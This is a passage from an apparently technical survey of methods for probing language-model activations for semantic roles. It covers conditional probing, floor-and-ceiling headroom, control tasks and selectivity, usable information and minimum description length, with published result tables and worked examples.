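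Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to five properties, none of them semantic roles. Baselined probing had suggested that RoBERTa loses part-of-speech information in its later layers. Conditional probing showed that these layers lose mainly what the embedding already supplied, and that the information context adds stays available much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers.

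Tenney and colleagues came close to a conditional probe for roles by concatenating the embedding with the top layer's activation as the probe's input. With this input from BERT-large, the probe scored 89.9 on core roles, 13.6 points more than with the embedding alone. A learned mixture of layers scored 94.6, which suggests that earlier layers hold role information that is missing from the top layer or harder to extract there.

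### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 13.6 points means more if the best possible gain was 15 than if it was 24. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, O a set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance, and I the full input to the model. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

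ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T) is the variance of T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O, a quantity known as R², and the ceiling is the same for I. For labels such as roles, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The main result is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

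share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and a share of 1 means it extracts all the useful information in the full input.

The gap between a simple predictor's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy can disappear in two ways, and both occur with semantic roles. One is that the simple predictor already does very well. If every test sentence were like "the boy kicked the ball", a predictor that used only the words would be nearly perfect, and no probe could show that the model had used grammar. The other is that the best achievable accuracy drops to the simple predictor's level. This happens at an early noun in a left-to-right model, because the text so far does not determine the noun's role.

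Garg demonstrates the second case with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a noisier kind of data, the ceiling on the probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of headroom it recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Without the ceiling, the drop in R² could look as if the model had stopped representing the quantity well. When the test used only linear probes, the conditional gain halved while the share stayed at 95%. Conditional probing correctly measured what the activations added, but it could not show without a ceiling that there was less to add.

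Garg then calculated floors for four published sets of language-model probes, using only the input text or, for the board game Othello, only the moves. The ceiling is 1 throughout. The first two rows give R² and the others give accuracy.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide, from their names | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City, from their names | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
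| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as the player's own, the opponent's or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, from a conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |

The two Othello results come from linear probes on the same model. The floor is based on which player placed each disc and ignores the flips that change a disc's colour. A linear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.74, which is below this floor, so it is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe gets almost everything right, which disc placement alone cannot explain. The age result is uninformative because an AI model wrote the conversations while playing a user of a given age. The wording therefore reveals the age,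 and a probe can hardly do better than a prediction from the wording alone.

Shares are unstable when the headroom is this small. For one probe of users' education, an accuracy of 0.93 against a floor of 0.97 gave a share of −117%. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases. The floor is also an estimate, which a better text classifier might raise.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows how much errors in estimating a baseline can matter. Braun used probes to look for signs that a model had trained on a benchmark's questions, and subtracted a baseline to correct for differences in wording. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits, the estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the random scores used to test significance. Including this variation raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Role-probing studies that subtract a baseline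 should likewise estimate it several times and include its uncertainty in the result.

### Headroom for semantic roles

With BERT-large's lexical baseline as the floor and an assumed ceiling of 100, Garg's formula gives a share of (94.6 − 76.3) / (100 − 76.3) = 77% for core roles in the 2019 scores. This share and those below are approximate because the scores are F1, not accuracy.

| Labels | Share of headroom, with a ceiling of 100 | Ceiling that would give a share of 77% |
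|---|---|---|
| Core roles | 77% | 100 |
| Other roles | 43% | 90 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 30% | 88 |
| Proto-roles, web text | 14% | 85 |

Measured against a ceiling of 100, BERT-large captures most of what context can reveal about core roles, less than half for the other roles and very little for proto-roles. The true shares are higher than those in the table because even a perfect reader would score below 100. Annotators make mistakes and sometimes label similar cases differently, so no reader could match every label in the test set. If this noise limited the best possible score on core roles to 97, the share would be 88%.

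Noise could also change the ranking. The last column shows how low the other ceilings would have to be for all four shares to equal 77%. A ceiling of 90 for the other roles seems possible, because the line between roles such as manner and purpose is not always clear. For proto-roles, judging whether a participant was aware of an event is probably harder still, but a ceiling of 85 on web text would be only 0.9 points above BERT-large's score, so noise is less likely to explain that whole gap. Settling this would require measuring how well careful annotators agree on the same test items.

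The choice of floor can matter even more. ELMo recovers 72% of the headroom on core roles when the floor is its lexical baseline, but only about 20 to 34% when the floor is the two-word window, at the estimated 89 to 91 F1. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what ELMo adds to the words themselves, and the second measures what it adds to the words and their immediate surroundings. Garg advises reporting a series of floors in such cases, each with more information than the last. For roles, the series could start with the argument, then add the verb, the neighbouring words, and finally the order of the nouns and whether the clause is passive. On the four tiger sentences, the last of these floors would already be 100%, so those sentences could not show that a model represents anything beyond order and voice.

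### Trained models as ceilings

One way to avoid assuming a ceiling is to train a stronger system on the same labels and use its score. A strong system learns from noisy labels and faces a noisy test set, so its score already reflects some of the noise. Wu and colleagues used their full parser in this way, and compared it with the linear probe on grammatical relations as well as semantic ones:

| Model | Semantic relations, probe | Semantic relations, parser | Grammatical relations, probe | Grammatical relations, parser |
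|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 70.7 | 94.2 | 81.7 | 95.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.7 | 94.4 | 77.7 | 95.3 |

The probe on RoBERTa-base falls short by 23.5 points on semantics and 13.5 on syntax, and the pattern is the same for BERT. Wu and colleagues infer that pretraining makes syntax easier for a probe to recover than semantics.

The inference would be safer with a lexical baseline, meaning the score a probe gets from word embeddings alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this baseline were 40 on the semantic task and 64 on the grammatical one. The probe would then recover 57% of the possible improvement over the baseline on both tasks, and the difference between the 23.5-point and 13.5-point gaps would reflect only how well the words alone predict the answers. Wu and colleagues report no lexical baseline that would rule this out. The grammatical task also has an advantage because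 an algorithm selects the best complete tree for each sentence, which can correct isolated mistakes, while each semantic relation is predicted separately.

The probe did worse with RoBERTa-large than with RoBERTa-base, although the parser did slightly better with RoBERTa-large. Wu and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that larger models do not necessarily make structure easier to use.

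Griffiths and Musolesi use both a floor and a trained ceiling in their test of whether pretraining alone teaches semantic roles. They trained four transformers from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Besides comparing random layers with frozen pretrained ones, they fine-tuned each model, which means that training on the role questions adjusted every weight. Their normalised score has the same form as Garg's share:

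normalised score = (frozen − random) / (fine-tuned − random)

| Parameters in the layers | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The frozen scores show that larger models learn more about roles from pretraining, which adds 12.1 points in the smallest model and 18.6 in the largest. The normalised score in the last column still falls with size, because fine-tuning improves even faster.

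The role questions are an imperfect standard because the annotators who wrote the original questions found only about 72% of the answers that experts found. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that this noise cancels out when they compare conditions, which is reasonable as long as it affects all three conditions about equally.

A more serious weakness is that training still adjusted the token embeddings in both the frozen and the random condition. In the largest model, these embeddings contain about 23 million trainable parameters (about 30,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each), compared with 1,536 in the two vectors that pick out the answer. The random condition has the same number of trainable parameters, so memorization alone cannot explain the gap between the two conditions.

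But training may have shaped the embeddings to suit the pretrained layers in a way that was not possible with random layers. The 18.6-point gap would then reflect both role information that the pretrained layers already computed and new uses of those layers that came from training the embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi acknowledge this problem and ran two stricter checks.

In the first, they trained only the separator token's embedding and the answer vectors. The gap in the largest model shrank to 3.6 points, about 10% of the distance from the random score to the fine-tuned one. The gap was 2.7 points in the second-largest model, and the two smallest had no clear gap.

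For the second check, Griffiths and Musolesi trained separate probes on each layer of the pretrained models before any training on roles, using 500 examples. These probes scored between 10 and 26 F1, depending on the layer and the model. The scores are not comparable with those in the table because the probes had much less training data. Probes on the embeddings are a more useful comparison, and they scored about 10 points lower than those on the layers throughout most of pretraining. Context therefore helps even when the embeddings have not been adapted. However, random layers might also beat the embeddings by mixing in nearby words, and the paper's other comparison, with the same layers after the embeddings have adapted, does not test this. The separator test remains the cleanest evidence that pretraining put role information into the layers, though the effect was small in the two models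 that showed one.

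## Control tasks and the probe's own capacity

The baselines above change the probe's input, but they do not measure how much the probe can memorize from its labelled examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training the probe on a second task with random labels, called a control task.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". They build the control task in two steps:

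1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

A control task might randomly tag "dog" as a preposition and "ran" as a plural noun wherever they appear. The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, so always guessing the most common tag works about equally well on both tasks. The tag of "dog" doesn't help predict the tag of "cat", so the probe can't use a general rule. It has to identify each word from its activation and have memorized that word's tag in training.

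*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probes trained on a control task of this kind transformed the activations so that a given word had almost the same vector in every sentence. The probes had learned to discard the context, which makes sense because context has no bearing on the labels.

The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

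A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task, so its success is less likely to come from memorizing words.

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it appears. Barez and colleagues omit this condition when they describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If "dog" received a new random label at each occurrence, nothing a probe memorized would help it with new sentences. A probe of any size would do no better than guessing on them, so the control would not measure memorization.

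Even a perfect memorizer cannot know the random label of a word it has never seen. If s is the share of test items that also occurred in training, and c is the accuracy of the best guess on the rest, the highest possible control accuracy is

ceiling = s + (1 − s)c

With 95% of test words familiar and guesses right 13% of the time, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 96%.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for the grammatical dependency task, in which the probe identifies the word that each word depends on. The control randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

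### What the 2019 probes memorized

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo. The table shows their results for probes with default settings (1,000 units per hidden layer for the networks). The last two columns give the selectivity of the same probes after two kinds of change.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity with a chosen limit |
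|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 (rank 10) |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 (10 units) |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 (10 units) |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 (weight decay) |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 (weight decay) |
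| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 (50 units) |

On part of speech, the networks are only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, and that gain could easily come from memorization, since they also learn more than 92% of the random tags. The linear probe memorizes a lot too, getting 71.2% of the random tags right, probably partly because a small number of very common words make up much of any text.

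On dependency prediction, the network with one hidden layer is more accurate on the random rules than on real grammar. The networks still beat the bilinear probe by 3 to 5 points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Their text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their table lists 16.7 for the version with dropout and 6.6 for the default. Selectivities are not comparable between dependency prediction and part-of-speech tagging, because remembering one of three rules is easier than remembering one of 45 tags.

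Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting what a probe can learn:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cost the one-layer network only 0.1 points on part of speech, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. Limiting the rank of a linear probe's matrix has a similar effect.
- **Weight decay.** This penalty on large weights worked best on dependencies, but only at certain strengths.
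- **Less training data.** Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. On dependencies it also lowered real accuracy considerably.
- **Early stopping.** Halting training sooner made little difference on part of speech, though it helped the networks on dependencies.
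- **Dropout.** Setting a random share of the numbers to zero during training was the most popular method at the time, and it did not reliably make the networks more selective.

The bilinear probe is an exception to the finding on dropout. With dropout, its selectivity rose by 10 points and its accuracy by 1.4, a better result than it got with the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for it. Since bilinear probes suit semantic roles, dropout is worth trying on them.

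Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2) than on its second (96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps with tagging. The probe was barely more accurate on the second layer than on a random-weight baseline (96.3), but its selectivity was much higher than the baseline's 20.6.

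Later studies have applied the check to transformers. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on RoBERTa and report 96% accuracy on part of speech and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33. The selectivity for a network on ELMo was only 4.5, but the gap may have little to do with the language models, because the RoBERTa study used 17 tags instead of 45, a different collection of text and a different probe.

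The largest application of control tasks is *Holmes*, a benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues with 208 datasets, including some on semantic roles. They trained linear probes on each dataset. For the selectivity check, they used only models of up to 200 million parameters and found an average selectivity of 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Datasets with higher task scores also had higher selectivity, which they take as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because selectivity is the task score minus the control score. If control scores varied little between datasets, task scores and selectivity would correlate whatever the probes had learned.

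### A control task for semantic roles

Adapting the method to roles requires a decision about what the random label belongs to, because a role concerns two words. It could belong to the argument word, to the verb or to the pair. As an example, take two training sentences, "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther chased the lion", and one test sentence, "the lion punched the tiger". A coin toss decides between ARG0 and ARG1 for each noun, each verb or each pair:

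| Verb and argument | Set | Real role | Label by argument | Label by verb | Label by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| punched, tiger | training | ARG0 | ARG1 | ARG0 | ARG1 |
| punched, panther | training | ARG1 | ARG0 | ARG0 | ARG1 |
| chased, panther | training | ARG0 | ARG0 | ARG1 | ARG0 |
| chased, lion | training | ARG1 | ARG1 | ARG1 | ARG0 |
| punched, lion | test | ARG0 | ARG1 | ARG0 | ARG1 |
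| punched, tiger | test | ARG1 | ARG1 | ARG0 | ARG1 |

Labelling by argument most closely matches Hewitt and Liang's design. "Tiger" is always ARG1, so a probe that has memorized the three nouns gets both test items right. This control measures how easily the probe could exploit the fact that some nouns are usually agents. For arguments of several words, the random label can be assigned to the main noun, so that "the tiger" and "the old tiger" get the same label.

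A control task that labels by verb gives both participants of "punched" the same label, which never happens with the real roles in these sentences. It is also easier than labelling by noun, because there are usually fewer verbs than nouns to memorize. It is still useful with PropBank labels, because a probe can raise its score on the real task by memorizing which numbered roles each verb takes.

Labelling by pair requires the probe to memorize combinations. A probe that had memorized all four training pairs would get "punched, tiger" right but would have to guess on "punched, lion", so its expected accuracy would be 75%.

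A linear probe on concatenated activations also has trouble fitting random labels for verb-noun pairs, because it can only add a contribution from the verb to one from the noun. With 10 verbs and 20 nouns, there are 200 pairs to label. If the activations encoded only the words themselves, the probe would have to fit all 200 labels with 30 contributions, one per word. It would fail on many pairs it had seen in training, even if it could memorize every noun and every verb separately. It would therefore look more selective than a bilinear probe or a network, partly because it is linear. In practice, the noun's activation may also contain information about its verb, which would help the linear probe fit the labels.

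### When most test pairs are new

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured what share of test items had appeared in the training data with only one label. It was 90 to 98% for part of speech, but only 32% for the semantic roles in OntoNotes, where an item is a pair of spans, and 5 to 7% for proto-roles. A few more role pairs had appeared with several labels, but most test pairs were probably new.

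This keeps control accuracy low when the random labels are assigned to pairs. Suppose a probe scores 84% on real roles, memorizes everything it sees in training, and is right a third of the time when it guesses. The shares below for verbs and nouns are assumed, and the 32% for pairs comes from OntoNotes.

| Random label belongs to | Test items familiar from training | Control ceiling | Selectivity of the perfect memorizer |
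|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 98% | 99% | −15 |
| Argument noun | 90% | 93% | −9 |
| Pair | 32% | 55% | 29 |

All three rows show the same probe, which memorizes as much as any probe could. Its selectivity of 29 in the last row comes entirely from the number of new pairs in the test set. A researcher who reported only this figure could mistake the probe for one that memorizes little.

One remedy is to measure control accuracy only on test pairs that occurred in training, where a perfect memorizer would score 100%. Another is to write sentences that reuse a small set of verbs and nouns, so that every pair recurs. In either case, the study should report the ceiling next to the control score.

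The problem is most severe with the strict splits recommended for role probes, in which training and test data share no words. All three ceilings then fall to chance, and every probe in this example would have a selectivity of 51. Such a split already prevents memorized words from raising the real score, so a control task adds nothing on the same test set. To compare how much probes can memorize, a researcher needs a second test set with words from the training data.

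Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead removed the repeated items from the test sets of 17 datasets, using trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa. On 11 of the datasets, accuracy fell further for the untrained models. For example, on a task that divides sentences into short phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with trained BERT and 25% with untrained BERT. Probes on untrained models evidently relied more on memorization, which may explain why random-weight baselines sometimes come close to trained models.

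### Rules that need no memory

A control task detects only memorization, and many shortcuts for semantic roles require none. For example, if nine in ten transitive test clauses are active, a probe that always calls the first noun the agent scores 90%. On a control task that randomly assigns each noun one of two equally common labels, the same rule is right half the time. If the probe memorizes nothing, its selectivity is 40 percentage points, higher than any in the 2019 table, even though it does not distinguish agents from subjects.

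Reducing a probe's capacity does not solve this, because such rules are simple. A small probe may even favour them, since they take less capacity than a long list of nouns. The probe can also combine several pieces of information into a role that the activations do not encode as such. Let x be 1 if a noun comes first and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the clause is passive and 0 otherwise. Then

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

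where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, equals 1 for agents and 0 for patients in simple clauses with both. Two hidden units are enough to compute it. The 10-unit networks in the table would have room to spare.

Hewitt and Liang may have found a real case of this in part-of-speech tagging. Their network often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the network detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them.

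Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The network was 0.1 points more accurate overall, so they would expect the simpler probe to misrepresent the activations more often. That difference is too small to decide between the two interpretations.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control's design. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. This table needs no learned parameters and reaches the accuracy ceiling. Ambiguous words make the real task harder, although it is also easier because similar words behave alike. Subtracting the control score from the real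 score therefore compares tasks that differ in more than whether the labels are random.

They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, when memory is part of knowing a language. This objection has some force for semantic roles, because a probe has to learn some of PropBank's higher-numbered roles verb by verb. Penalizing it for this would favour probes that handle only ARG0 and ARG1 well.

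Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain about the label. That is reasonable for measuring the total amount of information, but researchers studying semantic roles mostly want to know how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction needs a formal definition, and codelength is one attempt to measure it.

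Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) pose a second challenge in *Probing via Prompting*. They append the phrase in question to the sentence and have GPT-2 predict a symbol that stands for the label, instead of placing a classifier on top of the model. For semantic roles, they append both the verb and the argument. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text. The table compares the accuracy of this prompting probe with that of a neural network and a logistic regression, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

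| Probe | Tags | Control tags | Roles | Tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights | Roles, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 85.46 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 33.36 |
| Network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 84.13 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 53.05 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 77.43 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 47.99 |

The two checks give conflicting results for the prompting probe. It scores 74.48 on the control tags, which gives it the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the network and 40.81 for the logistic regression. But when GPT-2's weights are random, the prompting probe scores lowest on every task. Its score on roles is 33.36, the same as always choosing the most common role. Li and colleagues therefore regard it as the probe that learns least by itself.

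To explain the conflict, the researchers question the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. GPT-2 cannot have encoded the random tags they invented, so the probe must learn them itself. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should be the same on any model. Yet all three probes did much worse on the control task when GPT-2's weights were random, and the prompting probe's accuracy fell from 74.48 to 7.66.

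The challenge shows that control accuracy does not simply measure the probe's own capacity. A probe must identify a word to recall its random tag, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang recognized this and used it to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Their random layers made words easier to memorize than ELMo's trained ones did, but they had kept ELMo's trained word vectors underneath, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. Control accuracy is therefore best treated as a property of a probe and a set of activations together. It can be used to compare two probes on the same layer, but a difference between layers may come from either how easily the probe can identify words or how the layers encode the linguistic property.

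The results also do not establish that prompting learns little by itself. On trained GPT-2, the prefix memorized more random tags than the network did, so it can store arbitrary labels. Li and colleagues mention another possible cause of its failure with random weights. The prefix works through the model's layers, and noise in those layers may prevent it from learning anything.

### Controls for other shortcuts

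Some recent studies use controls aimed at shortcuts other than memorized words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a case in which the labels were too predictable. On a task about the colours of objects, a probe on one Llama model had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the control probe. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing all the common ones. Comparing against the control prevented false positives for all six models in the study.

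Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the idea to positions in a text. For each token in a model's step-by-step reasoning, they copied the activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the activation.

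Activations from early in the reasoning produced correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by working out where in the text an activation came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe:

- The **origin control** gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can predict it only by recovering the position.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer reveal which activations succeeded.

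Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over 25 tasks. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control indicates how well a probe can read position from the activations, and the within-position control indicates how much knowing the position helps with the real labels. Knowing the position helps only slightly, so most of the probe's success must come from differences between activations at the same position. The probe for Qwen clearly failed on questions about causal judgement, which the averages don't show. It scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

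*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for models that track a changing quantity through a sequence. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves how common each label is at each position. On one task, the control probes stayed at about 24% accuracy, the level achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

A within-position control would detect the first-noun rule that word-level controls miss. In the example with 90% active clauses, a researcher could shuffle the real roles among the first nouns and, separately, among the second nouns. The first nouns would still be agents 90% of the time, so a control probe could reach 90% from position alone. A probe that relied on the first-noun rule would also score 90% on the real roles, so its selectivity would be zero instead of 40 points.

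Shuffling the labels separately for active and passive clauses would be stricter, but in simple transitive clauses it would leave the labels unchanged, because the first noun is always the agent in active clauses and the patient in passive ones. Selectivity would then be zero even for a probe that had found a real encoding of the role. The stricter control is informative only if the data include clauses such as "the window broke" and "the boy ran", where the subjects have the same position and voice but different roles.

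## Measuring how easily roles can be read

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that memorize little. Pimentel and colleagues use a probe to estimate how much information a model's activations hold about a property such as a word's role, and they favour whichever probe is most accurate. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, implies that the activations can never hold more of this information than the sentence itself does.

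### The data-processing argument

Let S be a sentence, R the activations that a model computes from it, and T the role of one participant. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the role, in bits, before a reader sees anything. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has the activations. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Since the model computes R from S alone, the data-processing inequality gives

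I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The model computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they contain no information about the role that the sentence lacks. The activations and the sentence contain the same amount of information about the role if no two sentences produce the same activations, because an ideal reader could then recover the sentence from the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's activations are unique in this way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved this for left-to-right transformers. Under standard conditions, different texts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with the same activations. They recovered 20-token texts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average,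 by running candidate tokens through the model until the activations matched.

The proof covers models with random weights as well as trained ones, so at the full stop of "the panther was punched by the tiger", an untrained transformer has exactly as much information about who punched whom as a trained one. Any such model contains role information if the sentence itself determines the roles, so whether a model contains it is the wrong question. (At an early noun in a left-to-right model, the same reasoning applies only to the text so far.) A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine roles, and would reveal nothing about the model.

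Real probes are imperfect, and this is where the advice to use the most accurate one comes from. If q is a probe, its average loss in bits is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p, and it is never negative. The estimate H(T) − H_q(T | R) therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however large the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the role or the probe learned the task, because a probe estimates the information by learning the task.

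Pimentel and colleagues found that real probes can fall far short of ideal ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations identify the word, so they are at least as informative as its fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, probes predicted parts of speech better from fastText. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data, which is one reason they call for a definition of ease of extraction.

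### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a limited one. They introduced V-information, the measure behind conditional probing. For a family V of allowed probes, the usable information about the role is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

As before, H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach, and ∅ means the probe receives no activations. V must include probes that ignore their input, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

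A small case shows how a layer can create usable information. Suppose an activation holds only the x and y of the earlier example, which mark a first noun and a passive clause. In the four tiger sentences, a noun is the agent when exactly one of them is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. No linear probe can do better than assigning each role a probability of 50%, so

I_linear = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

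The earlier network with two hidden units labels every noun correctly, so the usable information is 1 bit for a probe family that includes it. If the next layer computes the role and stores it as a third number, even a linear probe can extract the full bit from that layer, although the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

Limiting the family also makes the measure easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for probes of limited complexity, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks at a rate of about 1/√N. However, the result depends on the family V, so a study has to report which one it used. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses the measure to compare representations.

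V-information describes the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier argument to account for the number of examples. Their measure is the information that a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples. It starts at zero, can be negative, and can increase when the input is processed. In their experiments, when examples were very scarce, the probe overfitted BERT's large vectors and predicted worse than it would have with no input. With unlimited data, the measure converges to V-information, or to ordinary mutual information if the family includes the true relationship.

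### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort of training it into one number, the description length. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the activations and their role labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. The sender needs fewer bits when the roles are easier to predict from the activations.

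In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. With n labels of K kinds and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

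- **t₁ log₂ K** is the cost of the first block. There is no trained probe yet, so each label costs log₂ K bits.
- **p_i** is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i labels gives to the correct labels in the next block.
- **−log₂ p_i** is the cost of that block. A label that the probe considers 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one it considers 95% likely costs 0.07.

In an invented example, 1,600 nouns are equally often agents and patients. Two probes, trained on different layers, both reach 95% accuracy, but one needs far fewer examples to do so. Each probe gives its preferred answer a probability equal to its accuracy, so encoding a label takes 0.29 bits on average at 95% accuracy and 0.97 bits at 60%.

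| Labels sent | Fast probe, accuracy | Fast probe, bits | Slow probe, accuracy | Slow probe, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 801–1,600 | 95% | 229 | 95% | 229 |
| Total | | 548 | | 891 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 1,600 bits. The fast probe compresses them by a factor of 2.9 and the slow one by a factor of 1.8, a difference that is not visible in their final accuracy.

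Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(label | activation)]

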